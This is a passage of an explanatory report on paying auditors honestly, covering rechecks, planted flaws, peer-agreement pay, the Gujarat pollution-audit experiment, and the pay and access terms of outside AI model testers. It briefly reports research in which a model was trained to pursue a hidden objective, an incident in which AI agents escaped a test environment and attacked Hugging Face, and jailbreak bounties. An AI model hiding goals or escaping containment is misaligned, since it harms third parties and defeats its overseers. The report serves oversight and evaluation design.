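One restriction is that an auditor can never earn more after a recheck than without one. In the example, the sponsor must then pay every honest auditor 1/ρ, which makes its total cost 1/ρ + 4ρ. The total is lowest, at 4, when the sponsor rechecks half the audits, and rises to 5 if it rechecks them all.

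The other restriction applies when the sponsor cannot commit to rechecking. If everyone expects honest work, a recheck only confirms it, so the sponsor will be tempted to save the money. It will recheck at random only if both choices cost it the same, so it must pay the auditor more when it doesn't recheck. To recheck half the audits credibly, the sponsor would have to pay 2 after a recheck and 6 without one. Its total cost would be 6 either way, so rechecking every audit would be cheaper.

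Random rechecks sometimes help under this restriction. In an example by Garbuz and colleagues with three possible levels of work, the best fixed plan costs 6.6, while the best random plans cost 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second.

A sponsor that hires the same auditor repeatedly can offer lighter future work as well as money. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies an agent that must work to learn something and is biased towards one of two actions. The principal can verify the agent's work at a cost, end the relationship, or give the agent less to do. Promising lighter work later reduces the need for verification in several earlier periods, and is useful even when verification is cheap. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, combined random rechecks with other reforms.

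### Planted flaws

A sponsor that plants a flaw in the system knows what the auditor should find. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proposes a payment scheme based on this idea for people who check an AI system's output, such as suggested image labels.

A checker who is paid for correct output can save effort by accepting every AI suggestion. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking improves the output only in that fraction of cases, so the checker has less reason to check as the AI improves. Suppose checking an item takes $1 worth of effort and always catches an error, and the AI errs once in a hundred items. The sponsor would have to pay $100 for every correct item to make checking worthwhile. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct items, the expected payment must grow at least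 in proportion to 1/p. They also state that the payment must grow without limit under any rule based only on accuracy.

The broader statement goes too far. Its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, but a sponsor that knows the rate can adapt the rule to it. For example, the sponsor could pay 158 for a batch of 100 items if all of them are correct. A checker that accepts everything has a 37% chance of being paid and expects to earn just under 58, while one that checks everything is certain to net 58. The sponsor then pays 1.58 per item instead of 100. It could also pay more for correcting an error than for confirming a correct answer, as the one-test contract does when flaws are rare. But both methods require the sponsor to know which ordinary items are correct.

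Planted errors avoid this. In the scheme of Yin and colleagues, the sponsor replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a random fraction ρ of items, called sentinels, and pays a bonus b for each sentinel that the checker corrects. In their simplest example, a checker that catches errors with probability e bears a cost of e²/2. It therefore expects

ρbe − e²/2

per item, which is highest at e = ρb. With sentinels in a tenth of the items and a bonus of 8, the checker catches 80% of all errors, however rare the AI's own errors are. The average bonus is 0.64 per item.

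The same approach works for an audit. If the sponsor plants a flaw in one system out of ten, and a test catches it half the time, the bounty must be at least 20 times the cost of a test to make the first test worthwhile. If the first two tests find nothing, it must be at least 74 times that cost to make a third worthwhile.

### If the auditor can tell which flaws are planted

The scheme depends on the auditor being unable to recognize a sentinel before doing the work. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels. The sponsor can alter correct answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave traces. It can also reuse real errors that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural but are limited in supply.

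If the checker has some idea which items are planted, the probability it assigns to an ordinary item being a sentinel takes the place of ρ. In the example, if this probability falls from 10% to 8%, the checker catches 64% of the errors in ordinary items instead of 80%. If the checker can identify every sentinel, it puts no effort into the other items, so the sponsor sees excellent results on the planted errors while the real ones go unchecked.

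An auditor that can tell planted flaws from real ones will report the planted ones and may sell the real ones elsewhere. If it can't tell them apart, it will report everything it finds, since any finding might earn the bounty.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated checkers that respond to pay as the theory predicts. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. It still outperformed them when the checkers' suspicion of ordinary items was 20% below the true sentinel rate. These savings depend on people behaving as the model assumes, which the simulations did not test.

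A planted flaw can be much larger than a wrong label. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. An auditor may therefore miss a planted flaw because it had too little access, and a sponsor that then withholds the bounty punishes the auditor for a limit the sponsor may have set itself.

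A sponsor can plant only the kinds of flaw it can think of, so the auditor may become good at finding those and neglect others. If someone else owns the system, the sponsor needs the owner's help to plant flaws, and the owner could then warn the auditor.

### Paying for a second opinion

The sponsor can have a second auditor examine the same system, but the second opinion may cost more than it is worth. In an example by Garbuz and colleagues, careful work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the sponsor, so it creates a surplus of 1. The sponsor cannot tell careful work from careless work without a second opinion. If that opinion also costs 1, it uses up the surplus and leaves the sponsor with nothing.

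The second auditor may also shirk. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that makes a monitor responsible for its own monitoring. He shows exactly when such a contract can work if the monitor's observations are private and costly.

A sponsor can try to keep two auditors honest by paying them when their reports agree, but if it pays the same for every match, neither auditor has a reason to test. Suppose a system has a flaw half the time, and each auditor runs one test on it without talking to the other. If there is a flaw, each test independently has a one-in-two chance of catching it. An honest auditor then reports no flaw three times out of four. The other auditor can match that report three times out of four by always reporting no flaw, and testing would not produce more matches.

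The sponsor can fix this by paying more when both auditors report a flaw, because that happens less often than both reporting none. If it pays each auditor 12 when both report a flaw and 4 when both report none, an auditor that expects the other to test honestly can do no better than to test honestly too. Honest testing by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither auditor gains by changing its behaviour alone. The same payments also allow two other equilibria.

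| What both auditors do | Expected payment to each | Cost | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report honestly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Always report no flaw, without testing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always report a flaw, without testing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Auditors earn more in both uninformative equilibria than they do by being honest. They do not need to make a deal, as long as each can guess what the other will do.

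The sponsor could rule out these equilibria by having a trusted expert check occasionally, but it would then do better to stop paying auditors for agreeing with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare the two approaches in settings such as students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can check a few grades. They consider a scheme that rewards students for agreeing with the assistant when there is a check and pays them unconditionally when there is not. They find that it gives stronger incentives than a large class of schemes that pay graders for agreeing with each other, and needs fewer checks.

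For example, suppose an expert who is always right checks one audit in ten, and the sponsor pays a bonus if the expert confirms the auditor's report. If unchecked audits earn a flat fee, a bonus of 40 is enough to make the auditor test. If unchecked audits instead earn 12 or 4 for agreement, and the other auditor always reports a flaw, the bonus would have to be 364 to make up for the agreement pay that the auditor loses by reporting honestly.

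### Reviewers who see the first report

In many organizations, later reviewers see the first report and can change it. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) asks what the sponsor must record to reward the first person's effort. Suppose effort adds Δ to the chance that the first report is correct. Let S be the chance that a correct first report is still correct after review, and R the chance that the reviewers correct a wrong one.

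A sponsor that eventually learns the truth, but has kept only the final report, can pay a bonus if that report is correct. The first auditor's effort then raises the chance of the bonus by

Δ(S − R).

A sponsor that never learns the truth, but has kept both the first and the final report, can pay a bonus if the two agree. Effort then raises the chance of the bonus by

Δ(S + R − 1).

The smallest bonus that works is the cost of effort divided by the relevant figure. If both figures are positive, paying for agreement takes a smaller bonus if and only if R is more than 1/2. The table shows the bonuses when effort costs 1, Δ is 1/4 and S is 0.9.

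| Chance that review repairs a wrong first report | Bonus for a correct final report | Bonus for first–last agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 5.7 |

When reviewers usually fix mistakes, the final report tends to be correct whether or not the first auditor worked, so its accuracy is little evidence of the first auditor's effort. A first report that passes such a review unchanged was probably right. But if reviewers approve everything, the first and final reports always agree, and no bonus for agreement can motivate the first auditor to work.

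If the truth never comes out, the sponsor must keep the first report in its original form. Ye shows that a final report alone is no evidence of effort if both states are equally likely and the review treats them alike, because the final report will then be "flaw" half the time whether or not the first auditor worked. If the sponsor both keeps the first report and learns the truth, it can ignore the reviewers and pay a bonus for a correct first report. With the figures above, that bonus is 4, the same as in the one-test contract.

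Review can be useless for judging the first auditor's effort if that auditor has a good reputation. In Ye's main model, each reviewer sees only the previous conclusion and one piece of new evidence. If the first report is already more reliable than the strongest evidence a reviewer could get, every reviewer copies it. Otherwise, with each additional reviewer, agreement between the first and last reports becomes a better indicator of the first auditor's effort, while the final report's accuracy becomes a worse one.

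Ye assumes that reviewers want to be right and that the first report always matches what the investigation found. But an auditor paid for agreeing with reviewers could instead report what it expects them to conclude.

The sponsor can prevent copying by hiding the first report from the second auditor. If the second auditor works honestly and is right with probability s in both states, then S and R both equal s, and the bonus for agreement is 4/(2s − 1). This is the same formula as for a noisy signal, so if the second auditor is right 80% of the time, the bonus is again 6.67. The sponsor also pays for the second audit.

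## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The contracts so far assume a sponsor that wants the truth and keeps its promises. In many audits, the sponsor is the firm under audit, which would rather have a clean report whatever the truth is. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they know of, the audited party hires its auditor directly.

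Such a firm can get lenient audits without bribing anyone. It can hire an auditor known to be lenient, which gives auditors that want work a reason to build that reputation. It can also take its business elsewhere after a bad report. In the three-test example, suppose a clean report brings the auditor future work from the firm worth 20, and a finding brings none. Under the contract that pays 10 for a correct finding and 6 for a correct clean report, the auditor would then hide any flaw it found. A regulator could restore honesty by paying 30 for a correct finding, which is the original 10 plus 20 for the lost work. It could drop the payment for clean reports, because the future work already rewards them, but its expected bill would still rise from 7.375 to about 13.1. The firm has no reason to offer such terms.

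Even if auditors are honest, a firm can get a clean report on a flawed system if it can end an audit that is going badly and hire another auditor. Three tests miss a flaw one time in eight. If a firm can quietly dismiss three auditors and hire a fourth, and each auditor's tests are independent, it will get a clean report on a flawed system 41% of the time. Anyone who sees only that report should put the probability of a flaw at 29%, rather than the 11% that three clean tests would normally justify.

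### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Farmers had sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered the audits in response, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of public programmes and supported the experiment described below.) Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

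The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors that told the truth were unlikely to find work, especially at the dirtiest plants, as J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies.)

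Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and a small profit.
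- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors did not expect this, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare reported with true pollution under both systems. The percentages below follow from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

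| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: rechecks | New system: auditors | New system: rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Only just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported about twice as many readings just under the limit as were found in rechecks.

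Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the change.

### Less pollution, mostly at the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

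The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly those polluting far above it. These plants faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% when readings were under 1.5 times the limit.

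The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Plants could also avoid bad news by filing no report. Roughly 30% filed none each year, at similar rates in the two groups. Duflo and colleagues find signs that the non-filers under the old system included especially dirty plants. Their estimate of the fall in false reports barely changes when they adjust for observable differences between plants that did and did not file.

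### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested random assignment, fixed pay, rechecks and pay for accuracy together, so it cannot show what each would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on each other. If the regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent readings. If it only added rechecks, an auditor that needed the plant's business next year would still gain from being lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

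The data offer limited evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so another change for those plants between the two years could have caused the jump. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized they could be rechecked there too.

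The accuracy pay looks too small to have produced honest work by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, while an auditor that fell from the top pay band to the bottom one lost only 17,500. An auditor that cared only about that year's money would have earned more by inventing its readings. Fear of losing future assignments, or of being struck off, may also have kept auditors honest.

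The formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the rechecks, so readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low. An auditor that guessed the average level of pollution correctly could have scored well without measuring anything. The scoring rules for a single test avoid this by paying for each report separately.

### The reform after the experiment

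In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks, but they needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors and plants have paid a fixed fee. As of 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks, and its officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

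The statewide system therefore lacks a central part of the package the experiment tested, and the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to how well the statewide system works. An auditor no longer has to please the plant to get hired again, but it can still save money by not measuring, or take a side payment from the plant.

No other state has tested the scheme. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it, but as of 2019 neither had changed its rules. Neither state had an existing group of outside auditors to build on. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken after more than two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

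India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. One rule requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but another lists audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines. Critics argue in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things) that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

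### Car inspections and credit ratings

In New York State, the fee for a vehicle inspection is fixed, but the customer still chooses the inspector. Private garages do the emissions tests, and a garage that passes a car may win its owner's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

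The study was observational, and areas with many garages may have different cars from other areas. But Bennett and colleagues find that competition increased leniency most for cars built before 1996, whose results are easiest to fake. The test on these cars measures exhaust at the tailpipe, and a mechanic can rig it by making a temporary adjustment or testing another car instead. Differences between neighbourhoods would not obviously explain why the effect was largest for these cars.

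Cheating of this kind is common. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of California, Mexico and New York which estimate that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail the test pass it fraudulently. In a covert 2001 check in Salt Lake City, nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another.

These results suggest that a fixed fee does little without control over who picks the auditor, and that more competition among auditors can make audits worse when clients want leniency. Competition can still reward accuracy if some clients value it. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues find some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under Gujarat's old system.

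Credit ratings raise the same problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), whose work Bennett and colleagues discuss, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency, and found a wider gap when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

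In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. An agency paid upfront keeps its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating. But the issuer can still hire a different agency for its next bond, so upfront payment removes only part of the pressure to rate favorably.

### An experiment on buying evidence

An independent auditor may still test too little. The contract models assume that auditors keep testing as long as the next test is worth more to them than it costs, but people may not behave that way. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025) provides some evidence of this from an online hiring experiment with 3,200 people.

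Each participant judged five candidates, one at a time, and said whether each had scored in the top half on a maths and science test. Participants knew the candidate's sex and what share of men and women in the pool had scored that well, which was always 40% or 60%. Half of the participants could then buy up to five signals about the candidate, while the other half had to look at all five. Each signal was either positive or negative and was correct 75% of the time.

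Participants earned $7 for a correct verdict and 50 cents for a wrong one, and they paid 5 cents for each signal. This payment rule is almost the same as the one-test contract that pays a fixed sum for naming the right state. The table shows how often a participant who used a fixed number of signals perfectly would be right, and how much each additional signal would add to expected pay.

| Signals seen | Chance of a correct verdict | Expected pay added by the last signal |
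|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 98 cents |
| 2 | 78.8% | 24 cents |
| 3 | 84.4% | 37 cents |
| 4 | 86.5% | 14 cents |
| 5 | 89.6% | 21 cents |

The best plan is to decide after each signal whether to buy another. Coffman and colleagues calculate that a participant who follows this plan always buys at least three. Suppose a candidate comes from a group in which 40% scored in the top half, and the first two signals are negative. The probability that the candidate scored in the top half is now only 7%. But three positive signals in a row would reverse that assessment, and that possibility is worth about 9.5 cents. Pursuing it costs about 6.9 cents on average, because the participant can stop at the next negative signal. The third signal is therefore just worth buying.

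Participants stopped much earlier than this. They bought 2.3 signals on average, fewer than three for 54% of candidates and none for 25%. In about half of all cases, another signal would have been worth more than 50 cents, ten times its price, given what the participant believed when they stopped. Participants who chose how many signals to buy were right 76% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had to see all five. Perfect use of five signals would have given 90%.

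Impatience is not an obvious explanation. Participants had to do a dull task of about the same length for every signal they skipped, and those who could skip signals took about three minutes longer overall.

The stakes were tiny, however. Only one participant in ten received a bonus for these verdicts, and it depended on one of the five candidates. A signal worth 50 cents was therefore worth 1 cent on average when the participant decided whether to buy it. Some people may reasonably have felt that another signal was not worth the mental effort, and Coffman and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A professional auditor with a large fee at stake might test for longer.

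### How people used the signals

Participants mostly understood the signals and moved their estimates in the right direction 92% of the time. But they were also influenced by how the group other than the candidate's had scored, which gave no information about the candidate. When 60% of a candidate's own group had scored in the top half, participants who could choose their signals gave a favourable verdict 67% of the time if the other group was weaker and 61% if it was equally strong. Candidates from groups with a 40% share likewise received fewer favourable verdicts when the other group was stronger.

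The participants most influenced by this comparison at the start were the least likely to buy any signals. Among participants who had to see all five signals, the comparison had no significant effect on final verdicts.

Participants were also less likely to buy another signal after one that agreed with the group's record. The chance fell by 3 percentage points when the first signal agreed and by 8 when the second did. At 5 cents a signal, it was still too early to stop, although it makes sense to want less evidence once the evidence agrees. The resulting mistakes mainly affected unusual candidates, such as strong performers from the weaker group. If auditors behave the same way, they will be most likely to miss a flaw in a system whose developer has a good record.

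Many participants in the experiment turned down signals worth several times their price. This is a problem for contracts that pay just enough to make the last test worthwhile, such as the bounty of 10 in the three-test example. A sponsor may therefore have to pay well above the calculated minimum, or require a fixed number of tests and check that the auditor runs them.

### Which predictions have been tested with people?

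Coffman and colleagues directly test the prediction that someone paid for a correct answer will keep buying evidence until it is no longer worth the price. Their participants stopped buying evidence too soon. The experiment could not test whether people invent or hide results, because the experimenters supplied all the evidence and knew who had seen each piece.

The experiment in Gujarat shows that a package of independence, rechecks and better pay can make auditors invent far fewer results. It provides little evidence about when auditors stop testing, because the rules fixed the number of visits and the researchers could see whether a reading was accurate but not how much work the auditor had put into it.

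Neither experiment tests the contract models' more specific predictions, for example that auditors will hold back a finding if the bounty is about to rise, that paying for correct clean reports will stop them from guessing, and that they will conceal a private lead if reporting it would cut their bounty.

This evidence also doesn't test the prediction that an auditor will leave midway for a better offer. In the New York data, it is the customers who leave, after an inspector fails them. A small change to the hiring experiment would test the prediction. After the first signal, the experimenters could offer participants a fixed sum to give up on the candidate, and see whether those who were still unsure were more likely to take it.

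## How are outside testers of AI systems paid, and which pay rules are proposed?

AI companies usually pay outside testers nothing or a fee that does not depend on what they find. Only bug bounties tie pay to findings. Few real arrangements look like the contracts in the earlier sections, but those contracts help show where real ones could go wrong.

### Fees that do not depend on the result

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out terms for the outside groups that assess its models. OpenAI offers all of them compensation in money or in credits for using its models. Some decline it, and no payment depends on the results.

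The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter in September 2026 for evaluators whose rewards don't depend on their findings. The researchers also want evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern and that do no other significant business with those companies.

A flat fee gives the auditor no reason to hide or invent flaws, but the auditor gets paid even if it skips the work, as it would with a fee per claimed test. Its only reasons to do the testing are then non-financial ones or indirect ones, such as its reputation, its sense of mission, or the fear that someone will notice if it doesn't.

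The letter, read literally, would also forbid the contract that pays 10 for a correct finding and 6 for a correct clean report. That would be a loss if the payer wanted the truth. But an AI company that set the payments itself would be tempted to pay more for favorable reports, and it is easier to check that no pay depends on the results than to check that a payment formula is fair.

Fees for individual assessments do not appear to be public. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI treat the agreement's terms as confidential, which may be part of the reason.

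### Who pays the testers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is funded by donations. It raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, and refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. But it accepts free model access and computing credits for testing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A tester that needs access to a developer's next model has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer pays it nothing. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also point to METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

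Transluce, another nonprofit, began a six-week assessment at OpenAI in December 2026. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

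Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers' letter, which came out on the same day as the partnership, would rule out an evaluator with that much other business with the developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent, and that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It is hard to say whether Accenture meets that standard, because a firm that large could withstand losing one client, but its evaluation team may depend heavily on Anthropic.

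### What testers may see and publish

Companies now let some testers work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. The terms vary a good deal.

| Tester and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
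| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Its own report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

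NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators. Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026, after their leaders had publicly promised the opposite. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

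Publication affects testers' incentives as well as informing the public. A tester that takes no money from the company probably works largely to publish its findings, so redactions reduce its reward. Suppose a published finding is worth 10 to the auditor in the running example, an unpublished one is worth nothing, and the auditor can prove what it finds. The auditor will then run all three tests. If it expects the company to block publication of half its findings, a finding is worth only 5 on average. The second test needs a reward of at least 6 to be worthwhile, so the auditor stops after one.

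OpenAI's terms soften this effect in two ways. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a finding that the public never reads may still have some influence. Transluce and Apollo Research are also allowed to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. Readers who learn that the company withheld important evidence can at least place less trust in a report that finds no problems.

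METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR similarly said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of these companies had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

### Who can end the testing?

In the contract models the auditor can stop testing early, but in AI testing the company can also stop it or prevent it from starting. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

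More often the company limits the time or the scope. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated and had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers.

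A clean report from a hurried search is weak evidence, and a reader can't always tell how weak. In the running example, if each test had a 25% chance of catching an existing flaw instead of 50%, the chance of a flaw after three clean tests would be 30% rather than 11%.

OpenAI also influences whom testers can question. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticizes the limits on outsiders' access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx says that talking to employees helps outsiders find their own blind spots, and objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for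 such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee's remark is a little like a private lead in Li's model, because it may help the auditor decide where to look but earns the auditor nothing without proof that others can check.

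Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Publishing the refusals discourages OpenAI from blocking a promising line of inquiry, since a refusal at that point looks suspicious.

Neither OpenAI's contract excerpts nor Transluce's list of terms covers ending the work early. A tester that leaves early may lose little money, because no pay is tied to completion. But under the excerpts, it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish what it has seen, and its own results on unreleased models count as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

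### What testers could earn elsewhere

The same excerpts let a tester use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI and for approved research and teaching. The tester therefore has almost no legal way to resell a finding about an unreleased model.

AI companies and outside testers want to hire people with the same training. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its donations, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* AI companies may also try to buy a testing organization outright. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. An assessor that expects such an offer has a reason to please the likely buyer, whatever its contract pays.

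The Indian Express reports that companies have discussed preventing evaluators who are embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would work like an exclusive contract, which can put off evaluators with better prospects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

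### Bounties for proven flaws

A bug bounty pays anyone who can demonstrate a flaw. Several AI companies have extended bounties from software bugs to safety flaws. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several jailbreaks. Participants had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI's also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

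These resemble the bounty on proven findings in the running example, because the company can check a claim by repeating the attack. But if nobody claims the prize, the company learns little, because it does not know how many people tried or how hard.

Paying only the first finder makes the bounty a race. Suppose two hunters each run one test, which costs 1, without seeing the other's result, and a coin decides who was first if both find the flaw. At least one finds it three times in eight. Each hunter wins the prize three times in sixteen, so the prize must be at least 16/3 (about 5.33) for both to test. The expected payment is 16/3 × 3/8 = 2. A single auditor needs a bounty of 6 to run the same two tests, which makes the expected payment 2.25. The race costs the sponsor less because neither hunter can skip a test and wait for a later one, so on average the hunters earn nothing beyond their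 costs. The race also wastes some work, since both hunters may find the same flaw.

Bounty hunters seem to be motivated by more than money. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate that a 10% higher bounty typically brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling a bounty would bring about 7% to 15% more. The estimate is for reports from a crowd, so it is weaker evidence about whether a specialist will spend months on one hard problem. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a safety filter for a week in February 2025, participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and four winners shared $55,000. That is about $15 an hour, less than most security experts charge.

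### Rival buyers and worthless reports

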